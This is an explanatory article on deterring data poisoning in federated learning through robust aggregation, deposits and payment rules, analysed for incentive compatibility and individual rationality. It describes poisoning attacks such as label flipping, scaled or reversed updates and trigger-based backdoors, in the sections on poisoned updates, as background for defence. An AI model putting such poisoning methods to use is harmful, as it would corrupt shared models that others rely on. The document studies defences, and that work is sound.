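# Incentive compatibility and individual rationality in mechanisms that deter data poisoning

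## Federated learning, poisoned updates and the idea of deterrence by payment

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Phones, hospitals or companies each train on their own data and send only the resulting update to a central server, which combines the updates into a shared model. Since the server never sees the data, it cannot check directly whether a participant trained honestly, or trained at all. A participant poisons the model by deliberately sending a damaging update.

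Most defences against poisoning are statistical ones, in which the server looks for unusual contributions and discards them or reduces their influence. A smaller body of research tries to change participants' reasons for poisoning by using rewards, penalties and access to the finished model. Researchers aim to give these mechanisms incentive compatibility, which means, roughly, that honest work is a participant's best choice, and individual rationality, which means that an honest participant does at least as well by joining as by staying away.

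### One round of training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard procedure, federated averaging. In each round, the server picks a random subset of the participants, called clients, and sends them the current model's parameters, a long list of numbers. Each chosen client adjusts these numbers in small steps that reduce the model's error on the client's own data, and sends back the result, called its update. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more training examples, and uses the average as the model for the next round.

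McMahan and colleagues put clients that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their work. They count it as a privacy advantage that the server can average updates without knowing who sent them. Paying for good updates removes some of that anonymity, because the server must know which account to credit.

A small example shows how easily one client can distort the average. Suppose three clients have equally large datasets and the model has a single parameter. Working honestly, they would send changes of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.1, and the server would move the parameter by 1.1. If the third client sends −5.2 instead, the average becomes (1.0 + 1.2 − 5.2)/3 = −1.0, so the parameter moves almost as far in the wrong direction. The third client could make the average equal any other target U by sending 3U − 2.2.

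Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that if the server combines updates by any weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single bad client can make the result equal any vector it likes. Their proof assumes the attacker knows all the other updates. A client without that knowledge will miss the exact target, but it can still push the average as far as it wants, because plain averaging doesn't limit the size of an update.

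### Kinds of poisoned update

The crudest attacks, such as sending −5.2 when the other values are near 1, are easy to notice. Label flipping is less obvious. The client changes the labels on some of its training examples and then trains exactly as instructed, so its update is a correct computation on false data. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits by replacing every label y with 9 − y on 5% of the machines, so that a 0 became a 9 and a 1 became an 8. Accuracy under plain averaging fell from 88.0% to 76.8%, although those machines sent only values of moderate size.

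A client can also leave its data alone and alter the update directly, for instance by adding noise, reversing its direction or scaling it up. This gives an attacker more freedom, because the update need not be one that any real dataset would produce. But Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of attacks and defences, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, that reversed or random updates differ so much from honest ones that robust methods detect them easily. More careful attackers therefore keep their updates close to the honest ones.

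Backdoor attacks differ from both in their goal, which is a model that behaves normally on ordinary inputs and misbehaves only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small pattern in an image. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for these attacks, describes how a client can plant a backdoor through its training data or by manipulating its update. A backdoored model can score well on any test that lacks the trigger, which makes it difficult for a server to pay by quality.

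### Robust aggregation and the honest majority

The usual defense is robust aggregation, in which the server replaces the average with a calculation that limits the influence of outliers. The server can take the median of each parameter separately. In the three-client example, the median of 1.0, 1.2 and −5.2 is 1.0, close to the honest clients' average of 1.1. Alternatively, the server can use a trimmed mean, dropping a fixed share of the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averaging the rest. Dropping one value at each end also leaves 1.0 here. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires an upper bound on the share of bad clients, so that the server trims enough. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the median brought accuracy back to 87.2%.

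Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. Let n be the number of clients and f the number of bad clients the server wants to withstand. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates, then keeps the single update with the smallest sum. Suppose five clients send 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and −5.2, with f = 1, so the server uses the two nearest updates for each sum. The sum for 1.1 is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, the lowest, and the sum for −5.2 is about 78. Krum returns 1.1, whereas the plain average is −0.1.

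The restriction to near neighbours is essential because two attackers could defeat a server that picked the update closest to all the others. One would send an update far from the rest to shift the group's centre, and the other would send that shifted centre, which the server would then pick.

Krum's guarantee holds only if 2f + 2 < n, where f of the n clients are bad, so withstanding one bad client takes at least five clients. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gives a slight adaptation that works whenever f < n/2, and no rule can tolerate a larger share of bad clients. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) measures a rule by the worst-case squared distance between its output and the honest clients' average, divided by the variance among the honest clients' updates. This ratio can stay finite only if honest clients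 outnumber bad ones, and even then it is at least f/(n − 2f). With 100 clients, this lower bound is 0.125 when 10 are bad, 2 when 40 are bad and 24.5 when 49 are bad.

If fifty clients send one update and fifty send another, the updates alone don't show which group is honest. Because of the division by variance, an attacker is also harder to detect when clients have very different data.

*A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment past this limit, in which 50 of 100 clients shifted every label by one class. Krum kept 81.6% accuracy on handwritten digits, so exceeding the worst-case bound does not make every run fail. On images of clothing, its accuracy was 0.33%. Guessing among ten classes would give about 10%, so the most likely explanation is that Krum selected poisoned updates and the model learned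 the shifted labels.

### Four motives

Robust aggregation is designed to handle bad updates regardless of why they are bad. Research in this tradition designs for the worst case, a participant that may do anything, including collude, and calls such a participant "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing. Payments influence a client only through what it wants, so an analysis of payments has to distinguish between clients' motives.

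A free rider wants the reward, or the finished model, without the work of training, and any damage to the model is a by-product. Raj P V and colleagues describe free riders who send random numbers, train on a small part of their data, or train on a small dataset and pretend it is large to collect a larger reward.

Other clients do train, but they want a model that works well for themselves. A hospital with mostly elderly patients gains if the shared model fits elderly patients best, even if it fits other hospitals' patients worse. The same survey cites work in which selfish clients partly replace the shared model to make it favour their own data. The server can find it hard to distinguish such a client from an honest one with unusual data.

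*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies firms that train together and then compete for the same customers. In its simplest setting, the firms estimate an unknown average. Each firm's payoff rises with the error in the others' estimates and falls with the error in its own, and a weight sets how much its own error matters relative to the others'.

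Receiving the spoiled model need not deter a competitor from poisoning it, because the competitor knows what it sent and can undo its own distortion. In the three-client example, the third client sees an average of −1.0, adds back its distortion of (1.1 + 5.2)/3 = 2.1, and recovers the correct average of 1.1, which the other two clients never see. Dorner and colleagues find that competitors will often manipulate so heavily that training together becomes useless.

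A saboteur has no use for the model and wants to damage it, perhaps because it holds a grudge or because an outside party is paying it. An attacker's outside gain, G, is the benefit it expects from the damage, apart from anything the server pays. G is zero for a pure free rider but may be very large for a saboteur, and the server has no obvious way to find out how large.

### Mechanisms, best responses and deposits

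In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules designed so that people who follow their own interests produce the result the designer wants. A full description of one for federated learning specifies what each client can do (train honestly, poison, send noise, stay out), what each client and the server know, and what the server pays or charges given what it can observe. Each client's utility is its benefit from the outcome plus its payment, minus its cost. Commey and colleagues use these terms to describe a training round in which each client is privately either benevolent or malicious, and the server knows only the proportion of each. The server tests each update on a small dataset of its own and pays a fixed reward if the update passes.

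An honest client expects a payoff of q_h R − c and a poisoner expects q_p R − c, where R is the reward for an update that passes, c is the cost of training, and q_h and q_p are the probabilities that an honest and a poisoned update pass. Commey and colleagues set R = 10 and c = 2. If, for illustration, honest updates pass 95% of the time and poisoned ones 30%, the honest client expects 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5 and the poisoner expects 0.30 × 10 − 2 = 1. A client that sends random noise, which costs nothing to produce, also expects 1 if noise passes 10% of the time.

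Honest work pays the most here, but both kinds of cheating still pay more than not participating, which pays 0. A client with no useful data would therefore profit from sending noise every round, because it would occasionally be paid. Withholding the reward cannot stop this, because a client that spent nothing on its update has no expense to recover when it isn't paid.

A deposit D closes the gap. The client puts it up before the round, gets it back if its update passes and loses it otherwise. Confiscating the deposit is called slashing. The table uses the same figures with a deposit of 5.

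| Action | Expected payment minus cost, no deposit | With D = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 7.5 | 7.25 |
| Poisoned update | 1 | −2.5 |
| Random noise | 1 | −3.5 |
| Staying out | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of cheating now leave a client worse off than staying out. An honest client also loses a little, because its update sometimes fails the test by chance.

Three terms from game theory help describe how strongly such payoffs favor honest work. A client's action is a best response if no other action gives it a higher expected utility, given what the other clients do. An action is dominated if some other action gives the client a higher expected utility whatever the other clients do. A set of choices, one for each client, is a Nash equilibrium if each choice is a best response to the others, so no client can gain by changing only its own choice.

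With the table's figures, honest training dominates every other action for a client that cares only about payment and cost, because the server tests each update separately and the pass probabilities do not depend on the other clients. Suppose the server has no test data and pays two clients 10 each when their updates agree. If both train honestly, each gets 8 after costs and neither wants to deviate. The same is true if both train on labels flipped in the same way, because their updates still agree. Both situations are Nash equilibria, and neither action is dominated. A proof that honesty is an equilibrium therefore gives less assurance than a proof that poisoning is dominated, because it does not show which equilibrium the clients will reach.

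### Filtering an update and making it unprofitable

The same test may be a poor filter but an adequate basis for payment. A filter that passes 30% of poisoned updates is bad because those updates enter the model round after round. But if payment depends on the test, a poisoner ends up 6.5 worse off than an honest client when there is no deposit and 9.75 worse off when there is one. A client that would gain less than that from the damage has no reason to send a poisoned update. Dorner and colleagues mean this kind of deterrence when they say they aim to prevent manipulation and not merely to withstand it. Payments might also help where robust aggregation cannot, since the server can use its own test to assess updates without relying on a majority of honest clients.

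In practice, designers often combine filtering with payment rules. The server in Commey and colleagues' system refuses to pay for an update that fails its test and also leaves it out of the average, so the filter alone could be what protects the model. A filter treats a bad update the same way whatever the sender's motive, but a sender who fails loses only the cost of training and can try again next round. A payment rule makes failure more expensive, but it doesn't repair a model once a poisoned update has passed, and a saboteur whose G exceeds 9.75 will still find the attack worthwhile.

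## What incentive compatibility means when a client sends an update

Economists first defined incentive compatibility for a simpler problem than poisoning, in which a central body asks people to report private information, such as what an object is worth to them. The definition only partly fits federated learning, because a client also chooses how to train and what to send.

### Truthful reports

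The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the concept in 1972. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), it applies to a direct mechanism, in which each participant reports its private information (its "type") and a fixed rule turns all the reports into an outcome. The mechanism is incentive-compatible if truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning a best choice whatever the others report. Let t be a participant's true type, r its report, s the reports of everyone else, and u(r, s; t) its utility. The condition is

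u(t, s; t) ≥ u(r, s; t) for every t, r and s.

This requirement is strict. Hurwicz proved that in a standard exchange economy, no mechanism that meets it can reach an efficient outcome while leaving every participant at least as well off as before.

Later economists relaxed the condition. In the Bayesian version, a participant doesn't know the others' types but assigns probabilities to them. Truthful reporting only has to maximize the participant's expected utility, assuming the others are truthful too. If participants already know each other's types, they don't need to average over them, and the condition is that truth-telling is a Nash equilibrium.

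*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives an example that shows how much the relaxation matters. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller and either $20 or $100 to a buyer. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets a price halfway between them. If both tell the truth, a seller with value $0 expects 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $50 = $30. If he instead claims $80, he loses the sale to a $20 buyer but gets $90 from a $100 buyer, so he expects $45 and the mechanism is not incentive-compatible.

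Myerson repairs the mechanism by changing two of the cases. When the reports are $0 and $20, the price is $20, and when they are $80 and $100, it is $80. In both cases the sale goes ahead with probability only 5/6. The $0 seller now expects $33.33 whether he lies or not, so honesty is a best choice. But if he learns before reporting that the buyer has reported $100, honesty gives him $50 and lying gives him 5/6 × $80 = $66.67. The repaired mechanism is therefore incentive-compatible in the Bayesian sense but not the dominant-strategy sense, and it works only as long as the reports stay secret.

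*FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) describes a federated learning mechanism in which clients report what each training example costs them. The paper defines a mechanism as truthful if no client gains by misreporting, regardless of what the others do. After training, the server puts clients into random groups of three and pays a prize to whoever reported the middle cost. If a fraction F of all costs lies below a client's report, the client wins with probability 2F(1 − F), which is highest when the report is the median.

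In Bornstein and colleagues' model, a client with an unusually low cost reports it truthfully because it doesn't know that its cost is unusual. They assume every client believes its own cost is equally likely to be above or below anyone else's. A client that knew its cost was at the tenth percentile would win 18% of the time with a truthful report and 50% of the time by reporting the median. The truthfulness result therefore depends on what clients believe, which makes it weaker than the definition they state. It also covers only reports of cost, because they explicitly exclude malicious updates from their analysis.

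Designers sometimes settle for an approximate guarantee. In *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024) call a protocol ε-Bayesian incentive-compatible if a client that is truthful in every round expects a utility within ε of the best it could get, provided everyone else is truthful. The allowance ε covers the whole training run and is measured in units of utility, so whether it is small depends on how much utility is at stake. Even when ε is small, a client might distort its update heavily for a gain smaller than ε, so Chakarov and colleagues also require that the client's best response be close to truthful reporting.

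### The revelation principle

Suppose a server pays each client the cost it claims, and in equilibrium every client claims a quarter more than its true cost. The server could instead ask for true costs and add the quarter itself. Inflating a report under the new rules would then have the same effect as claiming more than a quarter above true cost under the old ones. Clients had already chosen not to do that, so they have no reason to lie.

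The revelation principle generalises this by showing that any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism is also an outcome of a direct mechanism in which truth-telling is an equilibrium. The proof starts with an equilibrium of the original mechanism in which a participant of type t sends the message m(t). The direct mechanism asks each participant for its type and sends the message m assigns to the reported type. If a participant of type t could gain by reporting t′, it could also have gained in the original mechanism by sending m(t′), which contradicts m(t) being its best choice in equilibrium.

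The principle mainly helps designers, who can search among truthful mechanisms alone. If they prove that no truthful mechanism achieves a goal, then no other mechanism can achieve it either. The principle doesn't make honesty cheaper, so the server in the example still pays 25% above cost.

### Hidden information and hidden actions

A client has the kind of private information Hurwicz had in mind, including its training cost, the quality of its labels and whether it would gain from damaging the model. But poisoning is an action, and the server cannot observe it.

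Myerson distinguishes honesty, or reporting private information truthfully, from obedience, or taking the action the plan calls for when others cannot easily monitor it. Economists call the problem of securing honesty adverse selection and the problem of securing obedience moral hazard. Myerson's 1982 version of the theory covers both. A trusted mediator collects everyone's reports and recommends an action to each person, and the plan is incentive-compatible if being honest and obedient is an equilibrium. When nobody has private information, only obedience matters, and Myerson's *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* requires that each participant do best by following the mediator's recommendation if it expects all the others to obey.

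In federated learning the server is the mediator, and its recommendation is an instruction such as "train on all your data and send the result". The revelation principle still holds with hidden actions, but it doesn't guarantee a good model. If clients in a badly designed system send noise in equilibrium, the equivalent incentive-compatible plan has the server tell them to send noise, and the model is no better. Incentive compatibility is therefore valuable only if the recommended action is the one the designer wants.

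Honesty and obedience also have to hold jointly. Testing them separately would miss cases where a client profits only by lying and disobeying together. Suppose a server pays by dataset size and checks that training took about as long as the claimed size implies. A client with 1,000 examples that claims 5,000 and trains normally gets caught. A client that admits to 1,000 and trains on five copies of each example uses more electricity for the same pay. But a client that claims 5,000 and trains on five copies of each example passes the check and collects five times the pay.

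An update is hard to classify because it is both a report about the client's data and the product of a hidden action. Chakarov and colleagues treat it as a report. A truthful client sends the gradient computed on its own data, and an untruthful one scales the gradient up or adds noise. Commey and colleagues treat it as an action, which is either honest or poisoned. They call their system a direct revelation mechanism, but clients never report their types, so they need to establish obedience.

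In Hurwicz's setting, telling the mediator the truth about one's type costs no more than lying. But a client's honest update costs c to produce, while some dishonest ones are free, so a payment rule has to cover the cost of the work as well as offset any gain from lying.

### Four claims of different strength

Let h be honest training and p be poisoning. Let u(a, b) be a client's expected utility when it takes action a and the others take actions b. A client that stays out gets utility 0. The table compares claims about updates, starting with the one that gives the least assurance of honest training.

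| Claim | Condition |
|---|---|
| Poisoning pays less than staying out | u(p, b) < 0 |
| Honesty beats poisoning when others are honest | u(h, b) > u(p, b) when everyone in b is honest |
| Honesty is best whatever others do | u(h, b) ≥ u(a, b) for every action a and every b |
| No coalition gains | No group can raise its total utility by deviating from honesty together, whatever the rest do |

The condition on coalitions uses total utility because members can share money. It covers groups of one, so it implies that honesty is best for each client whatever the others do. That implies that honesty is at least as good as poisoning when the others are honest.

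The claim that poisoning pays less than staying out is hard to place in this chain because it doesn't involve honest training. A server that pays no rewards satisfies it, since anyone who trains, honestly or not, loses c. Comparisons between honesty and poisoning don't imply it either. In the earlier example without a deposit, honesty paid more than poisoning, but poisoning still paid more than staying out.

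This is nevertheless the claim that Commey and colleagues prove under the name of incentive compatibility. They argue that a poisoned update almost never passes the server's test, so a poisoner expects about −c, which is less than the 0 it would get by not participating. (Staying out isn't one of the two actions in their formal model, although the proof relies on it.)

Individual rationality fills part of the gap. If an honest client expects at least 0 and a poisoner expects less than 0, then

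u(h, b) ≥ 0 > u(p, b),

and honesty beats poisoning for any b for which both inequalities hold. The argument is valid, but it compares honesty only with poisoning and staying out. A client may have other options.

### A mechanism that deters poisoning and still fails

Suppose a server requires no deposit and pays R = 10 for an update that passes its test. Training costs the client c = 4, whether it trains honestly or on corrupted data. Honest updates pass with probability q_h = 0.98 and poisoned ones with probability q_p = 0.05. A client can also return the current shared model unchanged, which costs nothing and passes with probability 0.9.

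| Action | Expected payment minus cost |
|---|---|
| Honest training | 0.98 × 10 − 4 = 5.8 |
| Poisoned update | 0.05 × 10 − 4 = −3.5 |
| Copying the current model | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Staying out | 0 |

An honest client gains by taking part, and a poisoner loses. But copying pays 3.2 more than honest training, so the mechanism is not incentive-compatible when clients can copy. If every client copies, the server pays for a round of training and gets back the model it sent out. A paper that considered only honest training, poisoning and staying out could still correctly prove that honesty is the best of the three.

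The pass probability of 0.9 is plausible if the test is a fixed quality threshold, because a copy becomes more likely to pass as the shared model improves. The server could pay only for updates that do better than the current model. If copies then passed 5% of the time and honest updates still passed 98% of the time, copying would net 0.5 and honest training 5.8. But a client might train on only a tenth of its data. If that costs 0.4 and passes 95% of the time, it would net 9.1.

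A proof of incentive compatibility covers only the updates its assumptions allow. In the basic model of Chakarov and colleagues, a client can multiply its gradient by a number of size 1 or more and add noise. Returning the current model unchanged amounts to multiplying the gradient by 0, which is outside this range. The clients in this analysis also have no training costs, so they would save nothing by doing this. These assumptions are reasonable for studying clients who want to pull the model towards their own data, but they leave open whether the same payments would stop a client who wants to avoid the work of training.

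The result also depends on what the utility function includes. Commey and colleagues define utility as payment minus cost for both benevolent and malicious clients, which sets the outside gain G to zero even for clients whose stated aim is to damage the model. In the example above, a poisoner with G = 10 expects a utility of −3.5 + 10 = 6.5, more than the 5.8 from honest training.

### Innocently mislabelled data

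Suppose a hospital's software shifts every diagnosis code by one and nobody notices. The hospital trains as instructed. A hospital with identical records that shifted the codes on purpose would send the same update, so if payment depends only on the update, both hospitals must receive the same payment.

Whether the first hospital is honest depends on the definition. It was obedient, and it was truthful by Chakarov and colleagues' standard, since it sent the gradient computed on its own data. But with the figures above, its update passes only 5% of the time and its expected payoff is −3.5, so taking part isn't individually rational. Obedience also isn't its best action once it learns of the error. Commey and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that benevolent clients have clean data and almost always pass.

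One could define honesty as sending an update that improves the model, which would require clients to check their data. Payments could then encourage them to correct errors. A hospital that discovers the error can raise its expected payoff from −3.5 to 5.8, minus the cost of correcting the codes, so correcting them is better than staying out if it costs less than 5.8. This definition seems more useful for a server that cares about the finished model, though even careful clients will sometimes lose money.

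A hospital that only suspects an error is harder to deal with. If it believes its codes are wrong with probability x, honest training gives it an expected payoff of 5.8 − 9.3x, so it prefers training to staying out as long as x is below about 62%. If the server asks clients about their doubts and tells the doubtful ones to sit out, a hospital with x = 0.5 expects 1.15 if it hides its doubts and trains, and 0 if it admits them. The server therefore faces hidden information as well as hidden action, and would have to pay the hospital at least 1.15 to admit its doubts.

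### An honest equilibrium among dishonest ones

Incentive compatibility in the Bayesian or Nash sense guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium but, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out, not that it is the only one. In the earlier example, a server pays two clients 10 each when their updates agree. Suppose that training costs 4, copying the current model is free, and honest updates always agree with each other but never with a copy.

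| Client's action | Payoff if the other trains | Payoff if the other copies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 6 | −4 |
| Copying | 0 | 10 |

If each client expects the other to train, training is its best response, so the mechanism is incentive compatible in the Nash sense. Both clients copying is also an equilibrium, and it gives each of them a payoff 4 higher than when both train. Honest training is therefore not a dominant strategy, and the two clients can gain by agreeing to copy.

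Hammond (1993), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, warns that the truthful equilibrium is often one of several and not always the most plausible. He cites work by Demski and Sappington in which two agents who know about each other can jointly switch to an untruthful equilibrium that makes both better off. In the table above, the clients may both end up copying without talking to each other. A client that thinks the other will train with probability y expects 10y − 4 from training and 10(1 − y) from copying, so copying is the better choice if it thinks the other client is more than 30% likely to copy.

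Economists responded to this problem with implementation theory, which looks for mechanisms whose equilibria all lead to acceptable outcomes. Making honesty a dominant strategy is a more direct solution, and Hammond notes that it requires players to know much less about each other. The server in this example could make honesty dominant by sometimes training a model itself and comparing each client's update with its own result instead of the other client's. If its result always agreed with honest updates, checking more than 70% of the time would make honest training the better choice whatever the other client did, but the server would then be doing much of the training it pays the clients to do.

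## What individual rationality means for honest clients

A payment rule that punishes poisoning can also drive away honest clients, who are usually free to decline. Whether joining is individually rational for them depends on what they know when they decide and what they would do otherwise.

### What a client knows when it decides

Suppose a server pays R = 5 for an update that passes its test and keeps a deposit of D = 10 when an update fails. Honest training costs c = 2. Of 100 honest clients, 90 have typical data, and their updates pass with probability 0.98. The other ten have unusual data, and theirs pass with probability 0.6. An honest client expects

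q_h R − (1 − q_h)D − c = 15q_h − 12,

which is 2.7 for a typical client and −3 for an unusual one.

Economists define individual rationality in three ways, depending on how late a participant can withdraw. Narahari (2012), in *Properties of Social Choice Functions*, gives a formula for each and lets the value of staying out depend on the participant's type. Let t be a client's type (here, typical or unusual) and let s be everything else that affects its payoff, including the other clients and chance in the test. Let u(t, s) be its payoff from honest participation and w(t) its payoff from staying out, which is 0 in this example.

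| Version | When the client can withdraw | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Before it knows its type | Average of u(t, s) over t and s ≥ average of w(t) | Holds: 0.9 × 2.7 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.13 |
| Interim | Once it knows only its type | Average of u(t, s) over s ≥ w(t), for every t | Fails for unusual clients, who expect −3 |
| Ex post | After the outcome | u(t, s) ≥ w(t), for every t and s | Fails for any honest client whose update fails, who loses 12 |

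Each version implies the one above it. If a client's payoff is at least w(t) in every outcome, its average payoff over outcomes is also at least w(t). If this holds for every type, the average payoff across types is at least the average of w(t).

Ex post individual rationality is too strict a requirement for a rule that pays only according to the test, because the server would have to refund at least the cost of 2 to an honest client whose update failed, and a poisoner whose update failed would get the same refund. The dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* uses a weaker definition for mechanisms that involve chance, averaging over the mechanism's own random choices. A server that tests updates on randomly drawn examples could satisfy this definition for typical clients and still take 10 from a client whose update failed because of an unlucky draw.

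The ex ante version may persuade clients to sign up, but it won't necessarily keep them. A client that doesn't know its type learns about it from its results. After one failed update, the probability that its data are unusual rises from 10% to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.018) = 69%, and its expected payoff from another round falls from 2.13 to −1.23. If it looks only one round ahead, it leaves. About four unusual clients and two typical ones would be in this position after the first round. The interim version is therefore the most useful for a server whose clients know their own data or can leave between rounds.

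### Earning nothing or training alone

The example sets the value of staying out at 0, which is reasonable for a phone owner who could do little alone with a few hundred photos. A hospital with a large archive could train its own model. If that model would be worth 7 to the hospital and cost 2 to train, staying out is worth 5, and an expected payment of 2.7 after costs isn't enough to make the hospital join. It joins only if it also receives the shared model and values it at 2.3 or more. A shared model better than the hospital's own would easily meet that threshold, but the hospital might stay out if the server withholds or degrades the model as a punishment. If the server publishes the finished model, the hospital can use it without joining, so the payments alone must make joining worthwhile.

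Some definitions of individual rationality compare joining with training alone. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, require that each client receive a model at least as accurate as the one it could train on the data it contributes, however much it and the other clients contribute. The cost of collecting the data doesn't affect the comparison because the client pays it either way. For competing firms, such as those Dorner and colleagues study, the value of staying out also depends on how good their rivals' models become.

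### Honest clients with unusual data

An unusual client that expects −3 from joining and 0 from staying out will not join. With these payments, honest training is worthwhile only for clients that pass at least (D + c)/(R + D) = 80% of the time.

The harm to the model depends on what data the departing clients held. If the ten unusual clients are hospitals that hold most of the examples of a rare disease, the model will handle that disease badly. The server may not detect the problem, because the test data on which those hospitals' updates failed probably contain few cases of the disease.

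Departures can also cause further departures when the server judges each update by comparing it with the others. Suppose 20 honest clients each send one number: eight send 0.9, eight send 1.1, two send 1.5 and two send 2.0. The server fails any update more than two standard deviations from the average. The average is 1.15 and the upper limit is about 1.81, so only the clients at 2.0 fail. Once they leave, the average falls to 1.06 and the limit to 1.42, so the clients at 1.5 now fail. When they leave too, the average settles at 1.0. The test has removed a fifth of the clients and moved the average by 0.15 without any attack on the model.

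The server can keep the unusual clients by raising the reward or lowering the deposit. The table covers the same 100 clients and a poisoner that also has costs of 2 and passes 30% of the time. The last column shows the server's expected payments to honest clients in one round, minus the deposits it keeps.

| Payments | Typical client | Unusual client | Poisoner | Net cost to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
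| R = 5, D = 10 | 2.7 | −3 (leaves) | −7.5 | 423 |
| R = 10, D = 10 | 7.6 | 0 | −6 | 884 |
| R = 5, D = 2.5 | 2.85 | 0 | −2.25 | 457 |

Doubling the reward more than doubles what the server pays, mostly because typical clients, who would have stayed anyway, receive the higher reward too. Lowering the deposit is much cheaper, but a poisoner then needs an outside gain of only 2.25, instead of 7.5, to prefer attacking to staying out.

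The server wants honest clients for their data and loses nothing if attackers stay away, so individual rationality should make participation worthwhile for clients that train honestly, not for every participant. A client that joins with bad intentions but trains honestly can be paid like anyone else. But if poisoned updates passed the test 60% of the time at a cost of 2, just as honest updates from clients with unusual data do, any reward and deposit that kept those clients would also let poisoners break even. The server would need a test that recognizes unusual honest data more reliably.

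### Rewards paid in accuracy

Some mechanisms reward clients with a better model instead of money. Karimireddy and colleagues propose accuracy shaping, in which the accuracy of the model a client receives depends on how much data it contributes. A client that trains alone collects data until another example would cost more than the added accuracy is worth to it. If the server gave everyone the full model, only the client with the lowest collection cost would collect any data, and no more than it would alone.

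Under accuracy shaping, a client that contributes no more than its solo amount gets a model only as good as one trained on its own data. For each further example, the server raises the accuracy by slightly more than the example costs the client, until the client reaches the accuracy of the model trained on everyone's data. In equilibrium, every client contributes enough to get the full model. For one accuracy curve, Karimireddy and colleagues find that each client contributes between 1.5 and 3 times its solo amount when there are at least three clients and their costs are equal and low enough for them to train alone.

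Individual rationality barely holds here. The server turns the whole gain from collaboration into additional data, so each client ends up with the same utility as if it had trained alone. A cost of joining that the server overlooked, such as legal advice, could keep a client from joining. The mechanism also assumes that all data points are equally useful and that clients don't submit fake ones.

*Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) lets clients fake data, but studies a much simpler task than training a model. Each of n clients wants to estimate the average of the same normal distribution, whose standard deviation σ is known, and each data point costs c. A client chooses how many points to collect, what to submit, and how to compute its estimate from everything it has. It can submit any dataset it can construct from the points it collected,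 including an invented one. It wants to minimize its penalty, the expected squared error of its estimate plus its spending on data. Because the client knows nothing about the true average beforehand, the error is the worst case over all possible averages.

A client that works alone with k points has a penalty of σ²/k + ck. This is lowest at k = σ/√c, where it equals 2σ√c. With σ = 10 and c = 0.01, the client collects 100 points and has a penalty of 2, half from error and half from cost. If 100 clients collect ten points each and share them all, each has a penalty of 0.2. But a client that collects nothing and uses the other clients' 990 points has a penalty of 100/990, or about 0.1.

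Requiring ten points from everyone doesn't solve this, because a client can invent ten numbers and leave them out of its own calculation. It can also collect a few real points and use them to generate plausible fake ones.

Chen and colleagues therefore compare each submission with the other clients' data. In the example, the server gives a client ten of the others' points unchanged and adds random noise to the remaining 980. The variance of the noise is roughly ten times the squared difference between the average of the client's submission and the average of those ten points. For an honest client, this difference is typically about 4.5, and the client's overall penalty is about 0.39. A client that collects nothing and submits numbers averaging 20 away from the truth gets such noisy data that its expected squared error is about 3, which is worse than working alone.

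To prove that honesty is a Nash equilibrium, Chen and colleagues first show that, however many points a client collects, it minimizes its worst-case error by submitting them unaltered and giving noisier points less weight in its estimate. They then show that the penalty is a convex function of the number of points collected, and choose the scale of the noise so that the penalty is lowest at the recommended number. Total cost is at most twice the lowest possible. In the example, this is at most 40, compared with 20 under full cooperation and 200 if everyone works alone.

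Individual rationality follows almost immediately. A client inside the mechanism can collect 100 points and ignore what the server sends, which gives it the same penalty as working alone. Since honest participation is the client's best choice, it must be at least as good as working alone. The same argument doesn't work for deposits, because a client that has paid one can't return to the position it would have been in if it had never joined.

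This guarantee covers expected penalties but does not hold ex post, so an unlucky honest client could do worse than it would alone. In the example, that would require its average to differ from the comparison points by 16 or 17, more than three and a half standard deviations.

The theorem does not cover a client whose data really come from a different distribution. If its true average is 20 away from the others', the server adds as much noise to the data it sends that client as it would if the client had invented its numbers. But the client can ignore the noisy data and do as well as it would alone, whereas the deposit rule cost an unusual client 3 per round. Rewarding clients with accuracy therefore seems to harm honest outliers less than the deposit rule does, as long as they can ignore what they receive.

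The factor of two comes from letting clients both fake data and change the server's estimate. If they can withhold data but not fake it, returning everyone's data to any client that submits enough points achieves the lowest possible total cost. If they can fake data but must use the server's estimate unchanged, a version of the noise mechanism comes as close to the lowest cost as the designer likes.

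The mechanism also has dishonest equilibria. For example, all the clients could add the same constant to their data and subtract it from their final estimates. They would lose nothing, but any average the server computed for its own use would be wrong.

### Clients with different costs

Chen and colleagues assume that every client pays the same for data. When costs differ, the cheapest arrangement for the group can be unacceptable to one member. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three clients that pay 0.033, 0.066 and 0.1 per data point, again with σ = 10. The table assumes that the clients follow instructions and share all their data, except when they work alone.

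| Division of work | Points collected | Penalties | Total |
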